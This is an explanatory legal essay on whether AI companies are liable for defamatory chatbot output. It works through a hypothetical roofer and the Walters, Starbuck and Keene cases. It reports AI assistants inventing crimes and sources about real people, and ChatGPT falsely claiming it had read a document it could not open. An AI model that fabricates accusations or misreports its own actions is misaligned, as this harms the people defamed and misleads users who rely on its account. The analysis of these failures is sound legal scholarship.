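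Courts have continued to protect judgments when the basis for them is visible. In 1998 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for *Forbes* magazine over a column predicting that investors would lose enthusiasm for a company with a new sugar substitute. The court drew on an older test based on the choice of words, whether they can be objectively judged true or false, the surrounding text and the wider setting. In *McKee v. Cosby* (2017), the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a direct attack on someone's credibility. After the actress Katherine McKee accused Bill Cosby of rape, his lawyer wrote to a newspaper that she was not a credible witness, and pointed to published material about her past. The court upheld the dismissal of her suit on First Amendment grounds.

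Under the related doctrine of substantial truth, a minor error does not make a statement false if the accurate version would have had the same effect on the reader. If a court convicted a roofer of fraud in March 2021 and an assistant gives the date as May 2021, the roofer has no claim.

### Six sentences about one roofer

Calder Roofing has the same record as before: a current licence, three complaints about late starts and a dismissed suit over a leak. The table shows how an American court would probably classify six possible answers to the homeowner's question.

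| Sentence | What could prove it false | Statement of fact? |
|---|---|---|
| "Calder Roofing was convicted of fraud." | Court records | Yes |
| "A customer took Calder Roofing to court for fraud." | The docket | Yes |
| "Calder Roofing is a scam." | Evidence that it does the work it is paid for | Depends on the context |
| "Calder Roofing is known for dubious practices." | The absence of any such reports | Probably, because of what it implies |
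| "Calder Roofing looks unreliable, because three reviewers say work started late." | Only the reviews themselves | The conclusion is opinion |
| "Calder Roofing scores 3 out of 10 for trust." | Probably nothing | Usually not |

The fraud conviction is the simplest case. Adding "it appears that" or "in my assessment" would not turn the claim into an opinion, for the reason the Supreme Court gave in its Jones example.

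The company could invoke the doctrine of substantial truth to defend the sentence about the customer's lawsuit, arguing that the answer was nearly right because a customer did sue Calder. But fraud suggests theft, while a leaking roof suggests bad workmanship, so an accurate answer would have left the homeowner with a different view of the firm. The suit's dismissal makes that difference greater. The assistant could safely have reported the suit accurately, since many states also protect fair and accurate reports of court proceedings.

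Courts have disagreed about words like "scam". In 1987, before *Milkovich*, the First Circuit held that the word was too imprecise to support a property developer's claim, and people do use it for anything that costs too much. But the homeowner wanted to know whether Calder would take her deposit and disappear, and a "yes" answers that question. The setting also matters under the Fourth Circuit's test. Someone who asks an assistant about a company generally expects information, not the kind of argument found on a newspaper's opinion page.

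"Known for dubious practices" is the most difficult of the six. A court might find "dubious" too vague to be a statement of fact. But "known for" implies that a number of people have reported bad conduct, and the answer leaves out who they are and what they reported. If the only source is the fraud suit against Calder Exteriors, the implied facts are false for Calder Roofing. The Munich court reached a similar result when it classed nearly the same phrase as an opinion resting on an untrue basis.

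The sentence about late starts is unfair to Calder if the delays were short, but it is probably safe because the homeowner can see how little evidence supports it. This holds only if the disclosure is reasonably complete. If the site has 200 reviews and 197 praise Calder, the three complaints are true but give a false picture, and Calder could rely on the qualification in *Milkovich*.

No one can prove that Calder deserves a 6 for trust instead of a 3, and courts have often treated ratings as protected opinion. But the assistant could lose that protection by inventing facts about the score, such as by attributing it to a consumer organisation that never rated the firm. The homeowner may well choose another roofer whether she reads "3 out of 10" or "scam", but the legal test depends on whether anyone can prove the words false, so a company can publish a damaging answer without being liable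 for it.

English law has a defence of honest opinion, which also requires the statement to indicate its basis. But the defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. A company might find it hard to claim that it held any opinion of a roofer whose name none of its staff had ever seen. As of November 2025, British courts had not ruled on a defamation claim over AI-generated text, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025).

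### Accused of fraud, or found to have committed it

Two American lawsuits depend on the difference between an accusation and a finding. Sergii Grybniak founded Opporty, an online marketplace for small businesses, which raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors by selling crypto tokens. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, sued Grybniak and Opporty. It alleged that they had sold the tokens without the registration that securities law requires and had misled investors, for example by exaggerating the number of users.

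The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* reports that a federal court then ruled for the SEC on the missing registration but left the fraud allegations open, because the two sides genuinely disputed the facts about each alleged misrepresentation. Grybniak then settled without admitting or denying the allegations. He agreed to a $100,000 penalty and a court order that bars him from violating the registration rule and two provisions on misleading investors. His lawsuits describe the two provisions as negligence-based, meaning that the SEC can enforce them without proving an intent to deceive.

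In 2026 Grybniak sued Google and X over what their assistants had told users about this. Grok allegedly answered "Yes" and wrote that, according to the SEC and a federal court ruling, Grybniak had committed securities fraud. Another output in his complaints cited federal court rulings for the claim that he was "legally held responsible for making material misrepresentations". He alleges that the statements kept appearing after he told both companies about the errors.

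Grok's reference to the SEC is accurate, since the regulator did accuse him of fraud. Its reference to the court appears to be wrong, because no judge or jury found fraud and he never admitted it. The statement about misrepresentations is closer to the record, because he accepted a penalty and an order under provisions that deal with misleading investors, but it still presents a settlement as a finding.

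Google and X could argue that their assistants' answers were substantially true, because the accurate story is damaging too. Some readers would think just as badly of a man who paid $100,000 to settle a case that included fraud allegations. Grybniak would answer that readers treat a court's finding as proof, whereas a regulator's allegation leaves the question open. His argument seems stronger for the Grok answer. An assistant could have avoided the problem by writing, "The SEC accused Grybniak of fraud, and he settled without admitting it. A court found that he had sold tokens in an unregistered offering."

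The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, counted these as the eighth and ninth American suits of this kind. The earlier suits mostly involved fabrication or, in one case against Microsoft, confusing two men with similar names. Newspapers have long faced complaints that they overstated what a court document contained, so judges have plenty of precedent for a case like Grybniak's.

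### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, who hosts two syndicated American radio programmes about gun rights, sued OpenAI over statements ChatGPT had made to one person, Frederick Riehl. Riehl, who edits the gun-rights news site AmmoLand, had been Walters's friend for more than ten years and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued Bob Ferguson, then the attorney general of Washington state, and Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint.

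OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the exchange from the chat logs. Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them correctly. He then opened a new chat, pasted only a link to the complaint and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT claimed to have reviewed the document and described a lawsuit accusing the foundation's unnamed treasurer of embezzlement.

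Riehl could see that this was not the Ferguson case. He asked whether ChatGPT could read the link, and it answered "yes" and gave a summary that named Mark Walters as the defendant. When he asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT produced one that described him as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer. Walters had never held either post, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

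Riehl searched for news of the case and found nothing. The case number ChatGPT gave him belonged to an unrelated lawsuit, and when he asked for press reports, ChatGPT answered that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation and supposedly the man suing Walters, who told him the story was made up. Riehl learned this within about ninety minutes of receiving the accusation, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error.

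OpenAI had warned Riehl repeatedly. Its terms of use, which he had accepted twice, advised users to check the accuracy of the output. A line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He had already seen ChatGPT invent things.

The parties disagreed about whether Riehl had believed the story. OpenAI cited his testimony that he knew "something was off" as soon as Walters's name appeared. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted other passages from the same deposition, in which Riehl called the statements "very convincing" and said "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl had consulted his business partner, who also thought the story could be true. Riehl had not believed ChatGPT's statement that it lacked internet access, because its later answers seemed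 to show it could read the document.

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds, any one of which would have been enough.

She held, first, that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as stating actual facts. She relied on the general warnings, ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link, and the fact that its knowledge ended before the foundation sued. She also found that Riehl had not believed the accusation. That finding is open to criticism, because a judge who decides a case without a trial has to read disputed evidence in favour of the losing side, and Riehl's testimony was mixed on whether he believed it. Her conclusion about the reasonable reader does not depend on that finding.

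The judge considered fault under both negligence and actual malice. Walters had argued that it was negligent to release a program known to invent facts. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post by the American law professor Eric Goldman, quotes her answer that this would be strict liability, since a developer would then be liable for every mistake however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and had not rebutted OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company had worked hard to reduce such errors. The judge also classed Walters as a public figure for this purpose, so he had to prove actual malice. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) explains that he therefore had to show that someone at OpenAI was aware that this particular output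 was probably false. Walters argued that the warnings showed that OpenAI knew it was spreading falsehoods, but the judge counted them as evidence of care.

Walters also could not recover damages. He had agreed under oath that he was not claiming to have been harmed, and the judge held that this rebutted any presumption of harm. She added that because the output concerned a matter of public interest, presumed damages would have required actual malice, which he could not prove. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. Walters had called such a request pointless because Riehl already knew the accusation was false by the time Walters heard of it.

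Goldman thought the case was so weak that it offered only limited lessons. The law firm Haynes Boone lists situations the case did not test, including an output that many people receive, a reader who believes it, a company that already knows about the error and a claimant who can prove a loss. An ordinary dispute over a business's reputation could easily involve all of them.

### If nobody takes the answer as fact

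Judge Cason's reasoning about warnings depended largely on what happened in that one chat. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link, and he had the real complaint to compare with the answer. The homeowner asking about Calder Roofing in 2026 has no original document to check the answer against, and her assistant searches the web, displays links and does not normally tell her that the question is beyond it. She gets only the general notice that AI can make mistakes, and it is much harder to say whether that is enough.

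OpenAI cited several decisions in which courts had given weight to cautious language. Walters replied that in those cases the caution was part of the statement. In one, a consumer organisation had only advised "caution" in dealing with a charity. In another, the defendant predicted that a bad audit "should prove" fraud. ChatGPT had presented the accusation against Walters as fact, and the warning applied to every answer the program gave. Walters also relied on a 2008 Georgia decision, under which labelling a book a "novel" does not protect it if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing real events. *Milkovich* supports this argument, since a phrase attached to an accusation does not necessarily change what readers learn from it.

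Parody is the obvious example of a false statement that nobody takes as fact. AEI compares OpenAI's argument with the case of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim over a spoof advertisement in *Hustler* magazine because the jury thought no reasonable reader would believe it. But readers of a parody know the writer is joking and do not check whether the story is true. Judge Cason thought a reasonable user would have tried to verify the output before believing it, which people do with things they take to be claims about the world.

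It is also hard to see why anyone would use the product if the argument were right in general. Walters's brief pointed out that OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the public as a research tool. Eugene Volokh, quoted by UK Human Rights Blog, argues that a company cannot advertise a program as better than 90% of test-takers at answering complicated questions and then tell a court that its output is "Jabberwocky" (Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem). According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI also suggested that "probabilistic" output can never really be fact. But people act on weather forecasts, which are also probabilistic.

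In his other reply, Volokh accepts that users know about the errors. He argues that people also know rumour and gossip are unreliable, yet the law recognises that both can do great damage and often lets the victim sue. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins by saying that the story may not be true.

An accusation can lose Calder a job even if the homeowner doesn't believe it. Suppose she has equally priced quotes from Calder and a competitor, and thinks each firm has a 1% chance of being crooked. The assistant then reports that Calder has a fraud conviction. She remembers the warning and discounts the answer heavily, but still raises her estimate for Calder to 20%. She thinks Calder is probably honest, but she has no reason to take the risk, so she hires the competitor.

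Google has since made the argument about AI Overviews, its search summaries. In a Chicago case, an AI Overview allegedly stated that a man had a drug conviction and was serving a life sentence for multiple murders, according to the legal news service Mealey's (*Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues*, 2025). Google told the judge in January 2026 that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts (Mealey's, 2026). In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware case, Judge Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers before the parties had exchanged evidence about who saw them, and noted that Delaware law does not require proof that readers believed the statement. The Munich judges had rejected Google's similar argument that users know AI answers can be wrong.

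There is a reasonable case for giving warnings some legal effect. AEI argues that the *Walters* ruling encourages developers to be open about errors and journalists to check what an assistant tells them. That reasoning suits Riehl, whose job includes checking, but it suits the homeowner less well, because she was already checking when she asked the assistant about Calder. Developers can also add a general notice at almost no cost, and Goldman observes that if such notices are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind have no future. The case for warnings may weaken as assistants improve. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that the more people trust AI, the harder it will be to argue that a reasonable user does not take its answers as fact.

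A warning about one particular claim is much more useful to the reader. If the assistant writes that it found a lawsuit by the attorney general against Calder Exteriors, but nothing connecting that firm with Calder Roofing, the homeowner knows what to check and can look up both names in the state's register.

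## What fault must be proved when a machine made the error?

A roofer who shows that an AI assistant stated a false fact about their firm must still prove that the AI company was at fault before an American court will hold it liable. Usually a private person must prove negligence, and a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Courts developed both tests for statements that a person had written or approved. Nobody at an AI company writes or approves an assistant's sentences, so the claimant has to look for fault in how people designed the system or in what they did after they heard about the error.

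### Why American courts require fault

Until 1964, most American states held a publisher liable for a damaging falsehood even if it had made an honest mistake. The Supreme Court ended this for criticism of public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The newspaper had printed a fundraising advertisement for the civil rights movement that contained several errors. It said, for example, that the authorities had arrested Martin Luther King seven times, when the true number was four. L. B. Sullivan, who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, won $500,000 from a local jury, although the advertisement never named him.

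The Supreme Court overturned the award. The justices reasoned that people who argue about public affairs will inevitably get some facts wrong. If critics had to guarantee every fact, many would keep quiet even about true things, because they might be unable to prove them in court or afford to try. The Court therefore required officials to prove actual malice, and soon extended the rule to other public figures. Techdirt's *actual malice* coverage reports that in mid-2026 the Court declined to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's case against CNN, which he hoped would overturn the standard, though Justice Clarence Thomas criticised the rule again.

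Under a 1968 ruling, a publisher is reckless only if it actually had serious doubts about whether the statement was true. A careless failure to check is not enough. Few defendants admit to such doubts, so courts infer them from the circumstances, such as when the writer made the story up or the story was too improbable for anyone to believe.

*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) set the rules for private people. Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented a young man's family in a civil suit against the policeman who had killed him. A magazine linked to the John Birch Society, a far-right organisation, called Gertz a communist and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The Court held that private people need not prove actual malice, because they have less opportunity to answer in public and have not sought attention. But it barred states from imposing liability without fault. Eugene Volokh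 applies these rules to AI companies in posts on The Volokh Conspiracy, roughly as follows.

| Claimant and subject | Fault the claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Public official or public figure | Actual malice, by clear and convincing evidence |
| Private person, matter of public concern | At least negligence, and the company then pays for proven harm |
| Private person, matter of private concern | The Constitution may allow liability without fault, but almost all states require negligence |

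Calder Roofing belongs in one of the last two rows. Lawyers could argue over whether a roofer's supposed fraud conviction is a matter of public concern, but in nearly every state Calder would have to prove negligence either way.

### Whose knowledge counts

The *New York Times* had articles in its files that contradicted the 1960 advertisement. The Supreme Court held that this did not show actual malice, because a claimant must prove that the people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. Adams, the Delaware judge in Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, applied the same rule to an AI company in 2026.

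This rule is a serious obstacle for people suing AI companies, whose systems hold a great deal of accurate information. An assistant may even link to a page that contradicts its answer, but by the reasoning in *Sullivan*, that page does not show that anyone at the company knew the answer was false.

*Can AI Defame*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists a defence that goes further, which is that hallucinations do not result from human choice and so can never meet the requirement of knowledge or recklessness. This argument is strong when an assistant first invents a crime. It is much weaker after an employee has read a complaint about the invention and left the system unchanged, because that employee has a state of mind and has made a choice. It would also fail against a developer that deliberately built a model to smear someone. Starbuck alleges both kinds of conduct.

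### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck campaigns against corporate diversity programmes and had already sued Meta, which settled. According to his complaint against Google, he learned in December 2023 that the company's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a well-known white supremacist and, when asked, would argue for his execution. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into Gemini, and Starbuck complained publicly again. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had submitted her resignation.

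Starbuck then sent two letters, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which reached Google's legal department. The 22 outputs in the lawsuit date from 14 August to 17 October. They included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that a court had convicted him of violating a restraining order, and that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Four of them, all within two weeks, placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says the AI invented all of this and often invented sources as well. Google has not argued that any of it is true. A Google spokesperson told reporters that most of the allegations concerned Bard errors the company had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, but all 22 outputs came later.

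Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or harm. Adams rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and considers whether the claimant could win on them. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, while Delaware requires only that success be reasonably conceivable, which its courts have described as closer to possibility. *Can AI Libel You*, a discussion between Volokh and Jane Bambauer (2026), covers Delaware's "unusually permissive" rules. Such rules can attract claimants, and Claims Journal (2026) describes Delaware, the legal home of two-thirds of the Fortune 500, as a popular place to bring politically charged defamation suits.

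The allegation about audience size shows how little support the court required. Starbuck said that Google's AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users, a number he got from the AI itself. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to disbelieve almost everything the AI had said about him except this. Adams replied that the AI might keep track of its users, might have counted correctly, and might have answered without any manipulation by Starbuck. She inferred that at least some of those users had received some of the 22 outputs.

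Starbuck also described two people who had approached him. A woman asked about assault allegations after a member of her mothers' group found an AI-written biography of him, and a stranger believed he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name them yet.

Adams treated the two letters the same way. Neither side had given her copies, so she did not know which statements the complaints covered. But it was possible that the letters had identified the same 22 claims and reached the people who police the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but did not. Google argued that its lawyers were the wrong recipients. Adams was not convinced that the legal department was outside the responsible group, because running such a product is a team effort and almost no case law applies the rule to AI.

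Starbuck now needs evidence for these possibilities. His lawyer accepted at the hearing that the two people would probably have to give their names and testify. The letters will show what Google's lawyers knew, and internal messages may show who else knew. Google can bring evidence about its disclaimers and about what it could realistically have changed in the two days between the second letter and the first outputs. Starbuck must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, so the ruling is a poor guide to his chances at trial. Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory, but only for the purposes of this motion.

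### A chatbot's account of itself

Starbuck alleges that Google's AI confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" intended to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams took the allegation into account because she could not rule out, without evidence, that the AI was able to examine its own programming and had reported the result accurately. She called the theory sensational and left the circumstances of the confession for the parties to investigate.

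In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh calls a chatbot's replies about its own motives red herrings, neither admissions by Google nor even evidence of the facts. This is the better view, because a model writes about its own design as it writes about anything else, by generating likely continuations of the preceding text. When someone asks a chatbot about its motives after it has made a series of false accusations, a confession is a fairly likely continuation. Training also doesn't give a model a record of how people decided to train it. In the Walters case, ChatGPT misreported its own actions, saying it had read a document that it could not open.

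A model can sometimes report accurately on text it has been given, including the company's standing instructions. If those instructions told Gemini to disparage Starbuck, its reply might be a useful lead, but a court could order Google to produce the instructions themselves. Google may well also have records that show who asked about Starbuck, which could be used to check the figure of 2,843,917 users. A chatbot normally has no access to such records, and a model can invent a precise number as easily as a round one.

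The rules of evidence are also unfavourable to claimants. A claimant may normally use an opponent's admission, but the rules on admissions concern statements by people, such as a company's employees. A party that relies on a computer's output usually has to show that the process behind it gives accurate results, and Starbuck would have to show this for a system he accuses of constantly making things up.

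Gemini also told Starbuck that it had a "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him, as ABA Journal reports, but the conversations are good evidence only of what the assistant wrote. To test whether the tendency is specific to him, researchers could ask the same questions, many times each, about Starbuck and about two hundred activists of similar prominence on the left and the right, and count the false accusations. If he attracted far more than the others, he would have evidence of a pattern. That would still not show that anyone at Google wanted the pattern, which could also come from hostile web pages in the training data.

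### Keene v. Google

James Keene, the plaintiff in the Chicago case over false murder convictions, has better evidence of notice than Starbuck. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Keene, an author and television producer, pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiring to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to inform for the FBI in prison, where he helped gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was convicted, and Keene's conviction was expunged. Keene's memoir about this became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

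Keene alleges that between 24 May and 27 June 2025, Google's AI Overviews made four false statements about him:

- that he was serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions
- that he was serving one for the murders of three women
- that he had a conviction for drug trafficking
- that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina

The first three appeared in searches for his net worth, and the last in a search about whether he was still alive. Each overview linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the statement. The most likely explanation is that the overviews conflated him with Hall, who is the one serving a life sentence.

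On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let Keene sue over all of these except the drug-trafficking statement, which is close to the truth. Google argued that AI Overviews are only starting points for research, but Durkin thought that a person who types a name and "net worth" into a search engine wants facts. He also thought that links to outside sources suggest to readers that they need not look further. Durkin distinguished *Walters v. OpenAI*, which Google had cited, because the journalist in that case chose to use a chatbot he knew to be unreliable and received repeated signs that its output was wrong. The parties disputed whether a disclaimer accompanied the overviews, since test searches by Keene's lawyer had shown none.

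According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report from a small news site, Keene is a limited public figure, meaning a public figure only on a particular subject, and so has to prove actual malice. He says that he complained to Google on 27 May, on 31 May and again after 27 June 2025, and that Google apologised each time and blamed an AI error. If this is right, the overview that said he was in Butner appeared almost four weeks after Google had twice accepted that its statements about him were wrong.

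Keene amended his complaint on 14 October 2026 to include later overviews. He alleges that on 15 June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an overview again described him as serving a life sentence in Butner. In July another called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and in late September others called him a former drug kingpin and attributed his ten-year sentence to a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene says he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

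The alleged apologies are stronger evidence than Starbuck's letters, whose contents the court had not seen. But Keene still has to show who sent the apologies. A support worker who sends a standard apology may not have checked the facts or have any influence on what the search engine displays.

### How a complaint can lead to liability

The main theory of fault in both cases is that a company becomes liable for a falsehood if it keeps publishing it after someone has reported it. Volokh's *Large Libel Models* (2023) develops this theory into a proposal called notice-and-blocking. His main example is a man he calls R.R., for whom ChatGPT invented a criminal conviction and press quotations to support it.

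The process begins with a complaint that identifies the output and explains why it is false. Calder's owner might send a screenshot of the answer about a 2022 fraud conviction, along with the question, the date and a copy of the firm's licence record. A complaint that said only "Your AI is lying about us" would give the company very little to check.

The complaint must then make someone responsible know that the statement is false, or at least seriously doubt it. People often deny true accusations, and American courts have held that a denial alone does not prove that a newspaper knew its story was false. AI fabrications are often easier to check than newspaper stories. If an assistant cites an article that does not exist, an employee can establish this in minutes, and the claim does not rest on a confidential source. Conflation can take longer to check, because Google would have to find out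 that two similarly named firms have no connection.

The company must also have been able to do something about the falsehood. Software can compare each new answer that names R.R. with the reported falsehood and block a match before the user sees it. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no rule that required him to do so in his complaint. The question of how Google could have fixed it will be harder to avoid at trial, because a company that tried a reasonable filter and failed has not been reckless.

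Finally, the assistant has to repeat the falsehood to someone else. On this point, the theory works better against AI companies than against newspapers, because courts judge actual malice at the time of publication. A newspaper has usually published before the victim complains, so its refusal to print a correction is weak evidence of what its editors knew earlier. An assistant writes a new answer for every user, so any answer that repeats the falsehood after the complaint is a new publication by a company that already has the facts.

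The theory doesn't cover answers given before the first complaint. If an assistant accuses a public figure of rape for a year without his knowledge, he probably has no claim for that year unless he can show recklessness in some other way.

The rule that the responsible people must themselves have the knowledge also creates a gap in large companies. One employee may read the complaint and know that the statement is false, while another controls the filter and never hears of the complaint. Volokh writes of knowledge by "Google the company", but the rule Adams applied requires malice in the individuals responsible. If courts apply that rule strictly, a company could benefit from keeping its complaints staff and its engineers apart. Courts could avoid this by treating a manager who knowingly set up such a system as reckless, but they have not yet had to decide the question.

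### Whether one complaint covers the next answer

A newspaper that repeats a libel usually reprints the same words, while an assistant may never produce the same sentence twice. Suppose Calder complains about the invented fraud conviction in 2022. The assistant could next produce any of these:

- "Calder was found guilty of fraud in 2022."
- "Calder's owner pleaded guilty to stealing customers' deposits."
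- "Calder lost its licence after a safety violation."

The first has the same meaning as the reported answer, so Google could hardly claim to doubt that it was false. The second changes the offence and the person convicted, but anyone who had investigated the first complaint would have good reason to doubt it. The last is a separate accusation that Calder's complaint did not mention, so Google does not know that it is false.

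Writing on The Volokh Conspiracy about invented quotations, Volokh argues that a company notified of one false quotation has a duty to block that quotation, while a negligent design claim, based on the lack of a general check on quotations, could cover all the false quotations.

Claimants could argue more broadly that once a company knows its assistant keeps inventing crimes for a particular person, it has reason to doubt every new crime the assistant attributes to that person. If it keeps showing these accusations without any check, that looks reckless. The outputs about Starbuck support this argument, because the accusations kept changing while the theme stayed much the same.

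Keene's case shows the difficulty with the broader rule. He pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy and was sentenced to ten years, as his memoir describes. A filter that blocked every statement linking him to crime would remove this true history along with the false claims about murders. The September overview described a marijuana and weapons conspiracy, and a filter could catch the error only by distinguishing the false weapons claim from the true marijuana claim. The Munich appeal court's rule for fake social media profiles would be a workable compromise. It covers later profiles that are essentially the same as those reported, so applied to Keene it would cover the renewed claim about Butner but probably not the claim about guns.

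### Negligent design

Private claimants such as Calder don't need to wait for a second error, because the product's design can itself be negligent. But they do need evidence of that negligence, which Walters did not offer.

Volokh's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, compares negligence by AI companies with defective product design. In design cases, a claimant typically has to show that the manufacturer could have adopted a reasonable safer design. For an assistant, a safer design might include a program that checks whether a quotation exists, or one that looks up the court record before the assistant accuses anyone of a crime.

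A famous formula by the American judge Learned Hand gives a way to judge such a precaution. Leaving it out is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose an assistant answers 10 million questions a year about named firms and invents a crime in one of every 10,000 answers, making 1,000 false accusations. A check that costs one cent per answer, or $100,000 a year, would catch 800 of them. The company would pay $125 for each accusation prevented, so it should install the check if the average victim loses more than that.

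But the check also blocks some true accusations. If it blocks 2,000 a year, each worth $50 to the user who would have received it, the total cost doubles to $200,000, or $250 for each false accusation prevented. The check would probably still be worth having, since a lost roofing job costs far more than $250, but a less accurate check might not be.

Real claimants don't have these numbers, and the developer has most of the data. Public tests help somewhat. A claimant could cite Gemini 4 Argon, which hardly ever guessed on Artificial Analysis's benchmark, as proof that a more cautious design was feasible. The developer would reply that its users wanted answers, that Argon got far fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.2, and that a test without web search shows little about a product that searches.

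The strongest objection is that judges and juries would have to decide which designs are feasible, a technical question outside their expertise. Volokh accepts that this is a substantial drawback but points out that courts already decide such questions about cars, medicines and surgery. AI products change much faster than cars, however. A jury in 2028 that has seen three years of improvement might have to decide what was feasible in 2025.

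### Product liability and agents without intentions

Nina Brown, an American scholar of communications law, proposed in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023) that courts apply product liability to defamatory chatbots. The claimant would try to show that the product was defective, without having to find an editor who made a mistake. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal starts from Brown's idea.

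The main objection is constitutional, because the harm comes from what a sentence means and the Supreme Court has not allowed claimants to avoid the fault rules by bringing a different kind of claim. When Falwell sought damages for emotional distress over the *Hustler* parody, the Court held that he still had to prove a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Product liability also mainly covers personal injury and property damage, and courts have been reluctant to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a published guide, holding that the publisher had no duty to check the author's information.

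Jane Bambauer, a law professor, uses ordinary negligence law to ask when an AI company owes anyone a duty of care. In the introduction to her *Journal of Free Speech Law* article, posted on The Volokh Conspiracy, she writes that "careless speech has always existed on a very large scale". A duty to avoid careless speech would be broad. Her question matters most for people like the homeowner who hires a bad roofer after an assistant praises the company. In defamation, the duty already exists, and the dispute is about whether the AI company breached it.

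The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions. Courts would instead apply objective standards of reasonable care to the people and companies that build and use them. An employer can be liable for an employee's malice, but an AI assistant has no malice to attribute to the company. The proposal conflicts with *Sullivan* when the claimant is a public figure, because the Constitution then requires knowledge of falsity or recklessness, and only the Supreme Court could change that. For private claimants, the proposed standard is close to the negligence rule that nearly every state already has.

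Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, two computer scientists and a lawyer, argued in 2023 against blanket immunity for harmful AI speech and urged courts to examine how each system works and what design incentives their rulings create. This is sensible advice, but it makes outcomes hard to predict, because a developer may not learn until trial which technical detail the judge considers decisive. Some guidance may come from the American Law Institute, which is preparing a new Restatement on defamation and privacy. Lyrissa Lidsky, one of the professors drafting it, has discussed AI libel on the Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech Unmuted* podcast.

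Some arguments would excuse AI companies from liability whatever the standard of fault. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh concedes that once courts allow some claims, many more will follow, including unsound ones. In *The First Stab Theory*, on the same blog, he discusses what he considers perhaps the strongest argument for immunity, that an assistant's answer is a valuable first attempt at the user's own research. But many users stop there, as Durkin observed of people who read an AI Overview and see no reason to doubt it.

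### Whether the First Amendment covers the output

The constitutional limits on fault all assume that the defendant's words are speech protected by the First Amendment. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks that AI output is probably protected much as human writing is, and that the established exceptions, including defamation, also apply to it. *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025), an article from the James Madison Institute, a think tank, argues that developers express themselves by choosing training data, fine-tuning and guardrails.

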